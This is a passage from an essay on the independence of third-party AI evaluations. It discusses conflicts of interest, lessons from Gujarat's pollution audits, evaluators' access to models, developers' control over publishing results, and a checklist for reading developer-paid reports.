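Evaluators may be close to developers regardless of who pays them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues quote its description of "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, who often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Assigning a different evaluator from the same small circle would do little to reduce this entanglement.

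Expertise is a bigger obstacle to copying Gujarat's system directly. Random assignment worked there because any certified team could take the same samples. Someone who tests chatbots for schools may know nothing about hacking, so an AI fund would have to draw from a short list for each subject. If only two evaluators qualify, the developer can easily guess who comes next and try to win them over. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where starting with a new client is expensive, although a longer assignment gives the evaluator and developer more time to grow close.

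Some auditors think professional standards can protect independence while the client pays, but standards probably need regular, unannounced checks of the work itself. An evaluator with many clients and a valuable reputation does risk more by filing a false report, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat. But Gujarat also had certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of being struck off, and auditors there still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

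Standards can also keep auditors from competing to be the cheapest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, since a proper audit there cost far more than the usual price. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the White House accord and asks who audits the AI auditors.

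Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and strict accreditation could keep out cheaper rivals. Kalkar and colleagues have ties beyond their shared foundation, since two of them work at Humane Intelligence PBC and the other two at Civitaas Insights. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the Gujarat results than to any supplier's preferred rules, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

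For everyday AI systems, a sensible first step would be to let developers keep paying for tests and have someone else repeat a random share of them. A pooled fund is easier to justify for catastrophic risks, where outsiders would suffer most of the harm and passing an unsafe system could do very serious damage.

### Access, time and permission to publish

Even with independent money from a fund, evaluators could still depend on developers for everything else. Like METR's donors, the fund could easily pay for tokens that developers provide for free, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or more time to test it.

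Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator state what access it needs and for how long, and that the oversight body check that the request is proportionate. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding evidence.

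Developers' control over publication can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and developers block two of the four. Readers see eight reports, of which 25% are unfavourable, when the true share is 40%. Paying the evaluators from a pool would not change those figures if developers could still block reports.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts that show how such control can work. An assessor may use its findings for non-commercial research and academic publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". The terms treat both the assessor's own work and the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers have more freedom to publish results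 from versions that are already public.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such reviews, so the process does not block every report. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing permission. The restriction matters most when an evaluator finds a problem serious enough to stop a release, because under these terms the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public why the model was not released.

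Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. The public would get a statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. Developers could no longer hide that a system had failed. However, outside researchers would not see enough to check the evaluator's reasoning, so they would have to trust the oversight body to do it.

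Evaluators can also refuse work that falls short of the minimum conditions proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. This works only if most of the capable evaluators do the same, because otherwise a developer can hire one that accepts worse terms. A recusal rule from Stosz and colleagues (2025), which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation or whose immediate family does. The rule could exclude some of the best-qualified people, because former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie note.

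### How to read a paid evaluation

An unfavourable finding in a report that the developer paid for is usually more credible than a favourable one, because the evaluator had less to gain from it. For the rest of the report, a reader can ask:

1. **Who chose the evaluator?** Check whether the developer could have dropped this one after seeing early results and hired another.
2. **What else does the developer give the evaluator?** Count consulting work, free tokens and the prospect of future contracts as well as the fee. Ask whether the people involved own shares in the developer.
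3. **When did the evaluator get paid?** A fee due in advance or at fixed milestones is safer than one the developer can hold back until it likes the report.
4. **Who chose the tests and the scoring rules, and when?** A plan written before testing makes it harder to drop an awkward test or choose a convenient way to count failures.
5. **What did the evaluator ask for and not get?** Look for the version tested, the days of access and any missing data. If the report lists no limits at all, ask about them.
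6. **Who could change or block the report?** A developer's right to remove trade secrets is easier to justify than a right to refuse publication for any reason.
7. **Has anyone independent repeated some of the tests?** In Gujarat, auditors' reports looked plausible until someone else took the same measurements.
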